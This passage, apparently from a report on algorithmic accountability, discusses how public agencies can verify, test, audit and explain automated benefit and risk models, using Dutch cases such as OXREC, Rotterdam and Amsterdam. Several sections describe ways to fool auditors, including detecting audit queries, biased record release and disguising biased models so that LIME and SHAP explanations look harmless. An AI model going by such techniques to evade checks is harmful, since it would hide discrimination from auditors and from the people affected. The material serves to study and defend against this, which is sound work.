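An auditor can check the type of number, which every query in the new version must state. If the type is "real", the author has expressly allowed the verifier to ignore rounding, and the proof may not hold on the actual machine. The query can also declare that two networks are "equal", as individual fairness requires, and both must then come from the same model file. The query does not identify that file, so that people can reuse the query when a model changes. An agency therefore has to record separately which file it verified.

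The definition still has a gap because developers usually store the networks in ONNX, a format with no formally defined meaning. Roy and colleagues therefore list what such a meaning would have to supply and build the language around it. A working group began writing a formal definition for part of ONNX in 2024 but had announced no release date by 2026. Until the group finishes, a query has an exact meaning only if the reader assumes a meaning for the model file.

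### From the model file to the running program

Sometimes researchers verify a different network from the one in use. Some databases find records with several small networks, where the first one's output determines which network runs next. Verifiers could handle this switch only awkwardly or not at all, so the people who prepared the competition problem trained one larger network to replace the group. A proof about the replacement does not apply to the original. The old version of VNN-LIB encouraged a milder form of this, because comparing two networks meant merging them into a new file that nobody would deploy.

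Even the right file can give different results, because the programs and processors that run it may add numbers in a different order. The competition's organisers therefore check every counterexample with one fixed version of one such program, ONNX Runtime 1.26.0. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their verdicts repeatable but cannot settle borderline cases for every other version.

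An agency can narrow the gap by verifying the exact file that its live system loads and recording the versions of the file format and the software that runs the model. It can also run the cases closest to the pass mark through the live system and compare the scores with the verifier's bounds. It needs separate evidence to establish whether that file produced a particular claimant's decision. The agency has to repeat the check whenever engineers retrain the model, convert it to a lower-precision number format, or update the software that runs it.

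## What can testing and auditing show where proof is unavailable?

An agency that cannot prove a property of its system can still run the system on real cases and count the failures. A proof may be unavailable because the model is too large for a verifier, the supplier keeps the model secret, or nobody can write the right answer as a formula. The agency can use the failure count to estimate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. An audit, which is an examination by someone other than the builder, can show whether the test is credible.

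### What a clean sample supports

An agency draws $n$ past decisions at random, officials check each one, and they find no errors. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^n$. With 95 percent confidence, the agency can rule out every rate for which this chance is below 5 percent. The limit is therefore

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

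If a sample of 3,000 cases contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.1 percent, so a system that makes a million decisions could still get about 1,000 of them wrong. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, automated rules calculate allowances for 5.7 million households a year. At one decision per household, up to 5,700 decisions could be wrong despite the same sample result.

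One error in the sample raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$. Showing that fewer than one decision in 100,000 is wrong takes about 300,000 cases with no errors. At 20 minutes per case, officials would spend 100,000 hours checking them.

The limit applies to the average error rate over all cases, and the rate in a small group can be much higher. If 1 percent of applicants are refugees, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them, and finding no errors in those 30 cases only rules out error rates above roughly 10 percent. A system that wrongly refused one refugee in ten and nobody else would have an overall error rate of 0.1 percent. To establish the same limit for refugees as for applicants overall, an agency has to sample 3,000 refugees.

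### When the sample misleads

The calculation works only if the tester draws cases the way real ones arrive. Amsterdam had this problem with Smart Check, a learned model for selecting welfare applications that needed investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice.

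The difference matters because the same model's flags are less reliable where incorrect claims are rarer, as in the earlier example of two conflicting fairness measures. With that model's error rates, 89 percent of flags would be right if half of cases needed investigation, but only 38 percent would be right if 7 percent of cases did.

A test also needs correct answers to compare the model's outputs with. The city admitted that its label was open to subjective interpretation. If reviewers mislabel 2 percent of 3,000 cases, a perfect model will appear to make 60 errors, and the agency cannot detect an error rate of 0.1 percent. Having two officials judge each case separately would at least show how often they disagree. Their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct if both have seen the model's score.

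Finally, a sample describes the period it came from. If a large factory closes, thousands of people with redundancy pay may apply for benefits for the first time, and last spring's sample will contain almost nobody like them. The agency can compare incoming applications with the test sample each month to look for such shifts. But this comparison will not reveal a change in which decision is right for people in the same circumstances, so officials also have to keep checking decisions in new cases.

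### Looking for failures on purpose

Random sampling finds rare faults slowly, so testers also choose cases where they expect faults, such as incomes one cent either side of a limit. They can also test individual fairness by comparing decisions on pairs of cases, without knowing the right decision for either.

Every failure found in this way is a real counterexample. However, 40 failures in 1,000 cases chosen for their difficulty cannot be used to estimate how many of next year's applicants will experience a failure. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence that none exist. For example, the testing tools missed the unfair region in the law-student model.

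Regression tests check whether a change has introduced new faults. The agency stores past cases with their correct answers, including every case that once failed, and reruns them on each new version. It should also run the old and new versions on recent cases and explain each decision that differs. This comparison would have had a good chance of catching the Australian repair that led to 73 wrong penalties.

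The statistical guarantee, by contrast, covers only the version tested, so a retrained model must be tested again. The guarantee also weakens if the agency tests one version after another until one passes. When an unacceptable model has a 5 percent chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one of 20 such models passes is 64 percent. The agency should therefore keep a final sample that its developers never see, and should report how many versions it tested.

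### Running every possible case

Occasionally a system has few enough possible combinations of inputs that a tester can run them all. The Dutch probation service uses OXREC, a formula that predicts whether a suspect or offender will commit another crime. Its developers at Oxford fitted it to data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Dutch justice inspectorate reports running all of the more than 2.9 million possible combinations through both the published formula and the service's version.

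The two never agreed exactly. Since 2018 the software had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for people not in prison, and it gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. The service also applied the formula as if nobody had a severe psychiatric illness. For reoffending in general, these faults put 14 percent of the combinations in a risk category that was too low and 7 percent in one that was too high. For violent reoffending, they put 6 percent in the wrong category.

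These are shares of combinations, not of people, because rare and common combinations count equally. Yet the inspectorate's press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), says that the service misjudged the risk in about a quarter of its recommendations. The inspectorate had not examined how the scores affected actual advice. To estimate the share of people affected, it could have weighted each combination by its frequency among the more than 43,500 cases a year.

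The comparison showed that the software departed from the formula, but it did not measure how well the formula predicts. The developers had studied that before the launch, using data on 15,401 Dutch people. The formula scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect, down from 0.75 in Sweden. That study could not have revealed a programming error in software that the service had not yet put into use.

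The service has since stopped using OXREC. According to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), its director, Jessica Westerik, could not rule out that the faults had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought this very unlikely. Her view is hard to test because, although probation officers' final assessments matched those of the risk algorithms in about 80 percent of cases, the officers might have reached many of the same conclusions unaided.

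### How much an auditor can see

The inspectorate could make its comparison because it had the source code. Many auditors have less.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit invented cases and compare the answers | The training data, the error rate among real claimants, and whether claimants get the same model |
| Model and data | Run large tests, trace the effect of each input, and measure error rates if the data include outcomes | How officials use the scores, and whether this model is the one in use |
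| Whole process | Also examine contracts, access rights, staff instructions and the handling of flagged cases | Anything the agency never recorded |

*System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) proposes a checklist for the widest kind of audit, with 56 criteria covering the data, model, code and surrounding system, from development to assurance. Such a checklist can expose a missing safeguard that no query to the system would reveal, but a system can satisfy many of the criteria and still make bad decisions.

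The Netherlands Court of Audit examined both simple rules and complex systems in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Only three of the nine algorithms met all its basic requirements: those used to match traffic fines to vehicles, assess drivers' medical fitness and check benefit payments. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The National Office for Identity Data could not check for itself whether its outsourced software judged passport photographs correctly, and the police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias.

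The Court chose systems with high risk and impact, so its results do not imply that two thirds of all government algorithms would fail. A pass meant that the organisation had adequate controls, not that the Court had measured a low error rate.

The state secretary for digitisation promised to address the shortcomings. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. The government told parliament that the police had already taken most of the measures but had not documented them well enough. That may be true, but an auditor cannot confirm measures that were not properly documented. The Court also warned against simply switching systems off. After one agency withdrew an algorithm for assessing personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer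 warnings of possible misuse.

Two years later the Court counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that about half had no proper risk assessment, and only 5 percent appeared in the public algorithm register.

Even with full access, auditors cannot recover missing data. In 2026 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published an audit of iTrechter, police software that searches sensor data, such as number plates from motorway cameras, for suspicious patterns. Its report, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, covers 48 risks, and the police controlled most of them fully or partly. A prosecutor has to approve each search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police do not track what the hits lead to, so nobody can calculate how often the software points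 officers to an innocent driver.

### Rotterdam: the model without the outcomes

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a learned model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The model had 500 decision trees and 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance. The city selected the highest-ranked people for investigation, an average of 1,000 each year.

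Journalists spent nearly two years obtaining the model file and source code. According to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*, the city had refused to release the training data but accidentally included the actual records, without names, in the code underlying charts it sent.

The journalists isolated the effect of one input by making two copies of the data, changing that input for everyone and comparing the scores. People were about 2.2 times as likely to exceed the high-risk threshold with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. Changing several inputs at once had a larger effect. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to exceed the threshold. The journalists did not need to know who had broken the rules to run these tests.

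They needed that information to compare error rates, but the city withheld it on privacy grounds, so they could show that the model gave women higher scores but not whether it wrongly accused women more often. Their percentages also describe the training data and may not hold for the city's recipients. About half of the people in those data had broken a rule, compared with 21 percent in a random sample. People under 27 made up almost 7 percent of recipients but only 52 of the training records. This shortage is especially serious because age influenced the score more than any other input.

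The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50 percent better at finding violations than random selection. If random checks found violations by 21 of every 100 people, checks guided by the model would find violations by about 32, and the other 68 people would have done nothing wrong.

Rotterdam accepted the findings on bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times before pausing the model in 2021. According to a copy of the story at the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors had already warned of possible bias and found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them. The pause came well before the journalists published in 2023, although some later accounts credit them with it. The city's director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said Rotterdam had opened the model to scrutiny partly to learn from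 others. No other city among the dozens the journalists contacted gave them as much access.

### Amsterdam: a test before the pilot

Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems from the start. Its Smart Check model used 15 inputs, none of them sex, nationality or age, and was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants.

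| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then retrained the model, giving more weight to Western applicants who had warranted investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the chosen measure almost disappeared.

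In 2023 the city ran the new model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators, but the share of investigations that were justified hardly improved. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November.

The model probably flagged too many people because the city had trained it on data in which investigation-worthy cases were far too common, so the pass mark was too low. Nobody has explained the reversed bias, and some of it may be chance. If the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 12.2 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men, the relative gap would also be 22 percent. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, which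 includes zero. To measure such a gap to within one percentage point, the city would have needed about 7,000 people in each group, which would have taken more than two years at the pilot's pace.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing. In Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), he says the city could not "definitely" claim that the model did not discriminate. Groot Wassink thought continuing with a biased algorithm would be very hard to justify. Both positions are reasonable, but more testing would have meant more needless investigations of real people.

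The city had also tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that when the city stopped the pilot, it went back to this process without correcting it. It is unclear how directly the pilot compared the model with the caseworkers. Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports found that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there were no current caseworker figures for comparison.

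The journalists' audit also found that full-time parents were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that the retraining had widened the gap. The city confirmed that it had never tested for this. In its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects cases better than staff. It last edited the entry in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot had contradicted both statements.

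The researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can only really be established after it has happened. Amsterdam's first test is a partial exception because it exposed a bias before the model had affected anyone, but it did not predict the bias that appeared in the pilot.

### Showing the auditor a different system

An audited body can also cheat. In 2015, US regulators revealed that software in some Volkswagen cars detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An agency's supplier could likewise detect an auditor's queries, perhaps by the account used or by oddities in the invented records, and answer them with a fairer model. Vidal and Ferry note that models relying on different inputs often perform almost equally well, so accuracy figures might not reveal the switch.

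A public body can cheat even when every record it publishes is genuine. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara showed in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2020) how it could select decisions that look both fair and representative. For example, an agency might flag 300 of 1,000 people in one group and 150 of 1,000 in another. If it releases 500 records from each group and includes 100 flagged people in each set, both groups appear to be flagged at a rate of 20 percent.

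The auditor can prevent this by drawing the sample from the complete case register and checking the register against payment records. Comparing the records with the letters claimants received would expose false entries. If the agency had altered 5 percent of the outcomes, a comparison of 60 random cases would have a more than 95 percent chance of finding at least one alteration.

An agency could also change its model after the audit while keeping its answers to the auditor's questions the same. Yan and Zhang address this in *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) by choosing questions that leave little room for such a change. For example, if the auditor knows that a model flags everyone below a single income limit, it is enough to learn that the model flags an income of 500 euros but not 501. Any model of that type that gives the same two answers must treat everyone the same way, except people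 with incomes between those two amounts.

The method depends on knowing what type of model the agency uses. A very flexible model could memorise the audited cases and treat all other cases differently. Godinot and colleagues proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that, for models able to fit any data, no way of choosing questions beats random sampling. The auditor therefore needs other safeguards, such as keeping a copy of the model, mixing test cases with ordinary applications and returning unannounced. A cryptographic commitment can also fix the model file before the audit begins.

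Privacy law can leave an auditor dependent on the agency's honesty. Amsterdam could not share individual records, so the journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have invented the numbers but saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases, and some figures differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. If the city had archived the split and the code, an independent official with access to the records could have repeated the tests and found out why the figures differed.

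## How does verifying a model differ from explaining its decisions?

Verifying a model means determining whether it meets a requirement in every case within a given range, while explaining a decision means showing why the model produced one particular output. A model can meet the requirement even if its decisions can't be explained, and its decisions can be explainable even if it fails the requirement.

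Suppose a benefit model refuses anyone with a monthly income above 1,000 euros, and anyone above 900 euros who has a second nationality. A woman with an income of 1,200 euros asks why the agency refused her, and it replies that her income was too high. This explanation is true and complete, because the model would have refused her whatever her nationality, but it does not reveal that the model breaks the law against decisions based on nationality. A verifier would find the breach at an income of 950 euros, where the model refuses an applicant with a second nationality and pays an otherwise identical applicant without one.

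Now suppose the agency deletes the nationality rule, and a verifier proves that nationality no longer changes any decision. A man receives a refusal with the certificate attached, but he can't learn from it what to contest. The proof is valid even though the agency recorded his income as 1,050 euros when he earned 950. If he knew the recorded figure, he could send payslips to correct it.

Decisions made by hand-written rules are fairly easy to explain, since the program can log which rule applied and, if the agency has kept its rules traceable to the law, which provision authorised it. A learned model has no such rule to log, so researchers have built tools that vary a model's inputs and infer an explanation from how its outputs change.

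### Scoring the inputs

LIME, which Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single decision:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's record.
2. Run the complicated model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Find the weighted sum of a few inputs that best matches the model's outputs on the copies.

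Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write this as

$$\min_{g}\; \sum_{x'} \left[f(x') - g(x')\right]^2 \pi_x(x') + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is the simple substitute, $\pi_x(x')$ is the weight for closeness and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for using many inputs. The weights inside $g$ are the explanation. For the woman at 1,200 euros, they depend on how far the copies spread. If every copy has an income above 1,000, the model refuses them all and every weight is zero, which suggests that no input mattered. If some copies have incomes as low as 800, income gets a large weight and nationality a small one.

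SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. It starts from a reference group of other people's records and switches in the applicant's own values one at a time. Each input's score $\phi_j$ is the average change it causes over all possible orders of switching. The scores add up to the gap between the applicant's result and the group's average:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \text{average of } f \text{ over the reference group}$$

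There are usually too many orders to try them all, so a common version, KernelSHAP, estimates the scores from a sample. In Patel's *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), each explanation took about 2.5 seconds for a model with 12 inputs.

The choice of reference group matters a great deal. Take an applicant with an income of 950 euros and a second nationality, count a refusal as 1 and a payment as 0, and use a single reference person to keep the arithmetic short:

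| Reference person | Score for income | Score for nationality |
|---|---|---|
| 700 euros, no second nationality | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 950 euros, no second nationality | 0 | 1 |
| 700 euros, second nationality | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, neither the income of 950 nor the second nationality alone leads to a refusal, so whichever comes second gets the credit, and each averages one half. All three rows are correct calculations about the same refusal by the same model. An agency whose reference group consisted of low earners with a second nationality would report that nationality played no part.

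### What would have had to be different

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to another result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it or do better next time, without having to understand the model. To find one, a program looks for an altered record $x'$ that gets the desired result $y'$ and stays as close as possible to the real record $x$:

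$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x'), \qquad d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

In practice the program keeps raising $\lambda$ until the altered record gives a result close enough to the desired one. $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of input $k$, a measure of how much people typically differ on it. Dividing by it makes a change of 50 euros count for less when incomes vary widely. The distance also favours changing only a few inputs, which makes the answer easier to read.

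The applicant with an income of 950 euros has two short counterfactuals. She would have received the benefit with an income of 900 euros, or without a second nationality. Which one is "closer" depends on the weight given to a change of nationality. The formula sets this weight by dividing by the median absolute deviation, which is zero when most people give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, so the weight is undefined. A programmer then has to choose it by hand, and that choice can determine whether the applicant is told about the nationality rule.

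Wachter and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. Their first attempt produced impossible changes, such as a race of 0.3 when the only valid values were 0 and 1. After they restricted race to those two values, the program changed every Black student's race to white, which was good evidence that the predictions depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than any explanation of individual decisions.

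Counterfactuals are also less reliable as advice than they appear. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out that changing an input in a model does not necessarily correspond to an action in a person's life. A benefit applicant who learns that she earned 50 euros too much can check the figure, but she would be unwise to cut her hours because of it. They add that whoever writes the explanation has unchecked power to choose which inputs to mention.

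### True explanations that hide the reason

Slack and colleagues tested whether a dishonest builder could exploit these methods. They started with models that decided purely by race, using data on US defendants and on crime in US communities, or purely by gender, using German credit data. They then disguised the models so that the explanations would look harmless. LIME ranked an irrelevant input first for every test record in both race datasets and for 91 percent in the gender dataset. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. The disguise displaced the protected attribute from first place for 84 to 100 percent of records, but for only 67 and 71 percent in a second version with two decoy inputs. The models built to fool LIME still made the same decisions as the openly biased ones on every test record, and those built to fool SHAP did so on 75 to 91 percent.

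Both methods are weak because they judge a model by its answers on artificial records, which may differ from its answers for real people. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this particular attack. But a survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), ranks manipulation among the field's most significant findings and cites a proof that detecting such deception is NP-hard in general. An auditor who suspects discrimination would do better to test individual fairness directly on real records, or to run a verifier on the complete program, including any code that chooses between models.

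An agency that wants to hide something may not need a disguised model, because it can often choose among several true explanations. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied this with a model that predicts income from census records. They imagined a provider who claims to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes but secretly avoids any that alters sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the full code and the stated rule found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases, but in the first 100, 8 explanations were worse than the rule required. An auditor who drew 10 of those 100 at random would miss all 8 about 42 percent of the time.

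An auditor with less access has almost no chance of detecting cherry-picking. The search for counterfactuals involves random choices, and these choices alone changed the usual quality measures as much as the cherry-picking did. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the runs that avoided the sensitive attributes needed fewer changes on average. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust procedural rules more than detection afterwards. An agency could follow their advice by committing to the model, the search program, its random seed and the ranking rule before the first case arrives, so that anyone with access can regenerate every explanation.

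### When honest methods disagree

Explanations of the same decision can conflict even when nobody cheats. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen two explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted against the applicant according to one method and in the applicant's favour according to another. The researchers then used six methods to rank the seven inputs of a network that predicted reoffending. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two rankings tended to run in opposite directions for several defendants. In a follow-up survey, 86 percent of responses on how to settle such conflicts were either an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing.

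Counterfactual methods also disagree with one another. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten counterfactual programs on one credit applicant and got widely varying answers. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is true, because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

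Patel's experiment gives a better idea of which parts of an explanation deserve trust. He trained a model on census data, left it unchanged and replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. Depending on the bands, the decision changed for only 0.8 to 5.8 percent of the 120 people he studied. But for 45 to 94 percent, SHAP's score for age changed by more than its usual random variation although the decision stayed the same. The ranking of inputs hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. A refusal letter that lists the three main factors may therefore be fairly stable, whereas one that puts the effect of age at "12 points" would partly reflect how somebody chose to store ages. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel reran it. These results come from one model and one dataset.

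### Explanations with a proof

A formal explanation uses a verifier to remove the guesswork. It is a set $S$ of facts about the applicant that fixes the decision, whatever the other inputs might be:

$$\text{for all } x' \in X:\quad x'_i = x_i \text{ for every } i \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

The formula resembles the one for individual fairness, except that $x$ is now one real applicant. To find such a set, a program starts with all the facts and tries to drop them one by one. It uses the verifier to check whether the decision could change if a fact were free to vary, and drops the fact if it could not. With 30 inputs, this takes 30 queries and yields a set from which no other fact can be dropped. A smaller set might still exist, and finding the smallest can mean searching up to a billion combinations.

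For the woman at 1,200 euros, the set contains only her income. For the applicant at 950 euros with a second nationality, it contains both facts, because neither is enough alone. These answers do not depend on any choice of reference group or neighbourhood. The woman's explanation still does not reveal the nationality rule, and no better method could reveal it from her case, because the rule had no effect on her.

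A decision can have more than one proved explanation. If an applicant exceeds both an income limit and a savings limit, either fact is enough to refuse her. If the agency's letter mentions only income, she may successfully dispute that figure and then be refused again over her savings. The letter should list every sufficient reason so that she can contest the decision.

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) proves a different kind of statement, that a model would not make a particular mistake even if certain inputs changed. Its program, ViTaX, takes an image and an especially dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h sign, and ranks the pixels by how strongly they push towards that mistake. A verifier then establishes how far down the ranking all the pixels can be altered by a set amount before the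 dangerous answer might overtake the right one. Because the program halves the list at each step, an image with 1,000 pixels needs only about 10 queries to the verifier. A benefits agency could similarly tell a claimant that it would still have refused her even if her recorded savings were wrong by 500 euros. This would spare her a pointless correction, but she would also need to know what would have changed the decision. Choosing a particular mistake adds little here, since the only alternative to refusing a claim is granting it.

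Other researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by finding a circuit, a subset of its internal parts that is supposed to produce that behaviour without the rest. Most methods check a proposed circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs stay close throughout a small region around each chosen image. They remove parts from the circuit one at a time for as long as the proof succeeds.

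| Networks tested | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Time per sampled circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object pictures (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits held, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. The failure rate of the sampled circuits is a strong reason not to trust an explanation just because it fits a few examples. But the networks were small, the regions were narrow, and proving a second property took up to 90 minutes. A list of internal parts would also mean little to a claimant, though an auditor might use it to find the part of a network that responds to nationality.

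### Readable models and closed ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use interpretable models, which people can read directly, instead of explaining black boxes. She reasoned that a simple explanation that matched the model in every case would make the model unnecessary, while one that didn't would be wrong about some people's cases. Anyone who reads the two-line benefit model, for example, can see the nationality rule without LIME or a verifier.

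The main objection to simpler models is that they may be less accurate. *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), a briefing for legislators from the UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, reports that some tasks, such as spotting anomalies in video, may need complex models. It also reports the reply that a simpler model can often replace a complex one without losing accuracy. That reply is more convincing for benefit records, which are tables. An agency can test it on its own data by training both kinds of model and comparing them. Rotterdam's large model was only modestly better than random selection, and a short list of rules might have done nearly as well.

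A person can read a model without knowing its effects. Wachter and colleagues cite a study in which models built mainly from inputs that people considered fair were less accurate and slightly more racist. A list of 40 readable rules can also contain a conflict that no reader notices, so a verifier is useful even for such a list, and it will usually finish quickly.

*Accountable Algorithms*, by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, takes almost the opposite position, arguing that disclosing a system's code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. An agency can prove to a court that nationality never changes a decision while keeping the model secret, which protects a supplier's trade secrets and stops fraudsters from learning what to avoid. This is especially attractive for fraud detection. But a verifier checks only the properties that someone thought to write down. Suppose a model marks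 down people who apply at night. No specification would mention this, though an explanation given to a night nurse might reveal it, and the agency could then ban the practice and verify that the model complies with the ban.

Explanations also matter for reasons other than finding faults. A person who is given reasons can respond to them, and an agency that gives none treats the person as a case to be processed. That objection would remain even if the agency made no errors. Explanations produced by software only partly answer it, because respecting someone's autonomy in this way involves a paradox, as Barocas and colleagues note. To say anything useful about what a person could change, the decision maker has to know or assume a good deal about that person's life.

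### The right to an explanation

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided otherwise in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. The firm that made the assessment gave her a score that suggested very good credit and told her only that it had weighted certain data about her equally. An Austrian court suspected that this account did not match the assessment used against her.

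The Court held that people subject to a solely automated decision have "a genuine right to an explanation", mainly so that they can express their view and contest the result. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

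That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation and has the same weakness. An agency could tell the applicant with an income of 950 euros that 900 would have been low enough, and leave out her nationality. The duty to identify the data used should prevent this, since nationality is an input to the model in every case. The duty should even help the woman with an income of 1,200 euros, who would learn that the agency uses her nationality, although not that the model rejects other people's applications because of nationality.

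If an organisation believes that the explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A judge or regulator may therefore see far more than the claimant, and could ask for a proof about the model as well as an explanation of the decision.

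Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant adverse effects on the person. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The article also covers decisions in which an official took part, which matters because few important public decisions are fully automatic. But it applies only where EU law does not already grant such a right, and the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Someone refused a benefit on the basis of such rules would have to rely on the GDPR or national law.

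Neither right entitles a claimant to know whether the model's decisions in other people's cases are lawful. The table shows what each kind of evidence can establish.

| Evidence | Does the requirement hold for everyone in the range? | Why did this person get this result? | What would have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a property | Yes, for the property as written | No | No |
| Counterexample | No, and it shows where the requirement fails | Only if this person's case is the counterexample | Only for the case it describes |
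| LIME or SHAP scores | No | Roughly, depending on the settings | No |
| Counterfactual explanation | No, though it can expose a breach | In part | Yes, but there may be other ways |
| Formal explanation | No | Yes, though other sufficient reasons may exist | No |
| Verified "even if" statement | No | In part | No, it shows what would not have |
| Model short enough to read | Yes, if someone checks every rule | Yes | Yes |

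## How can outsiders check that the approved model made the decision?

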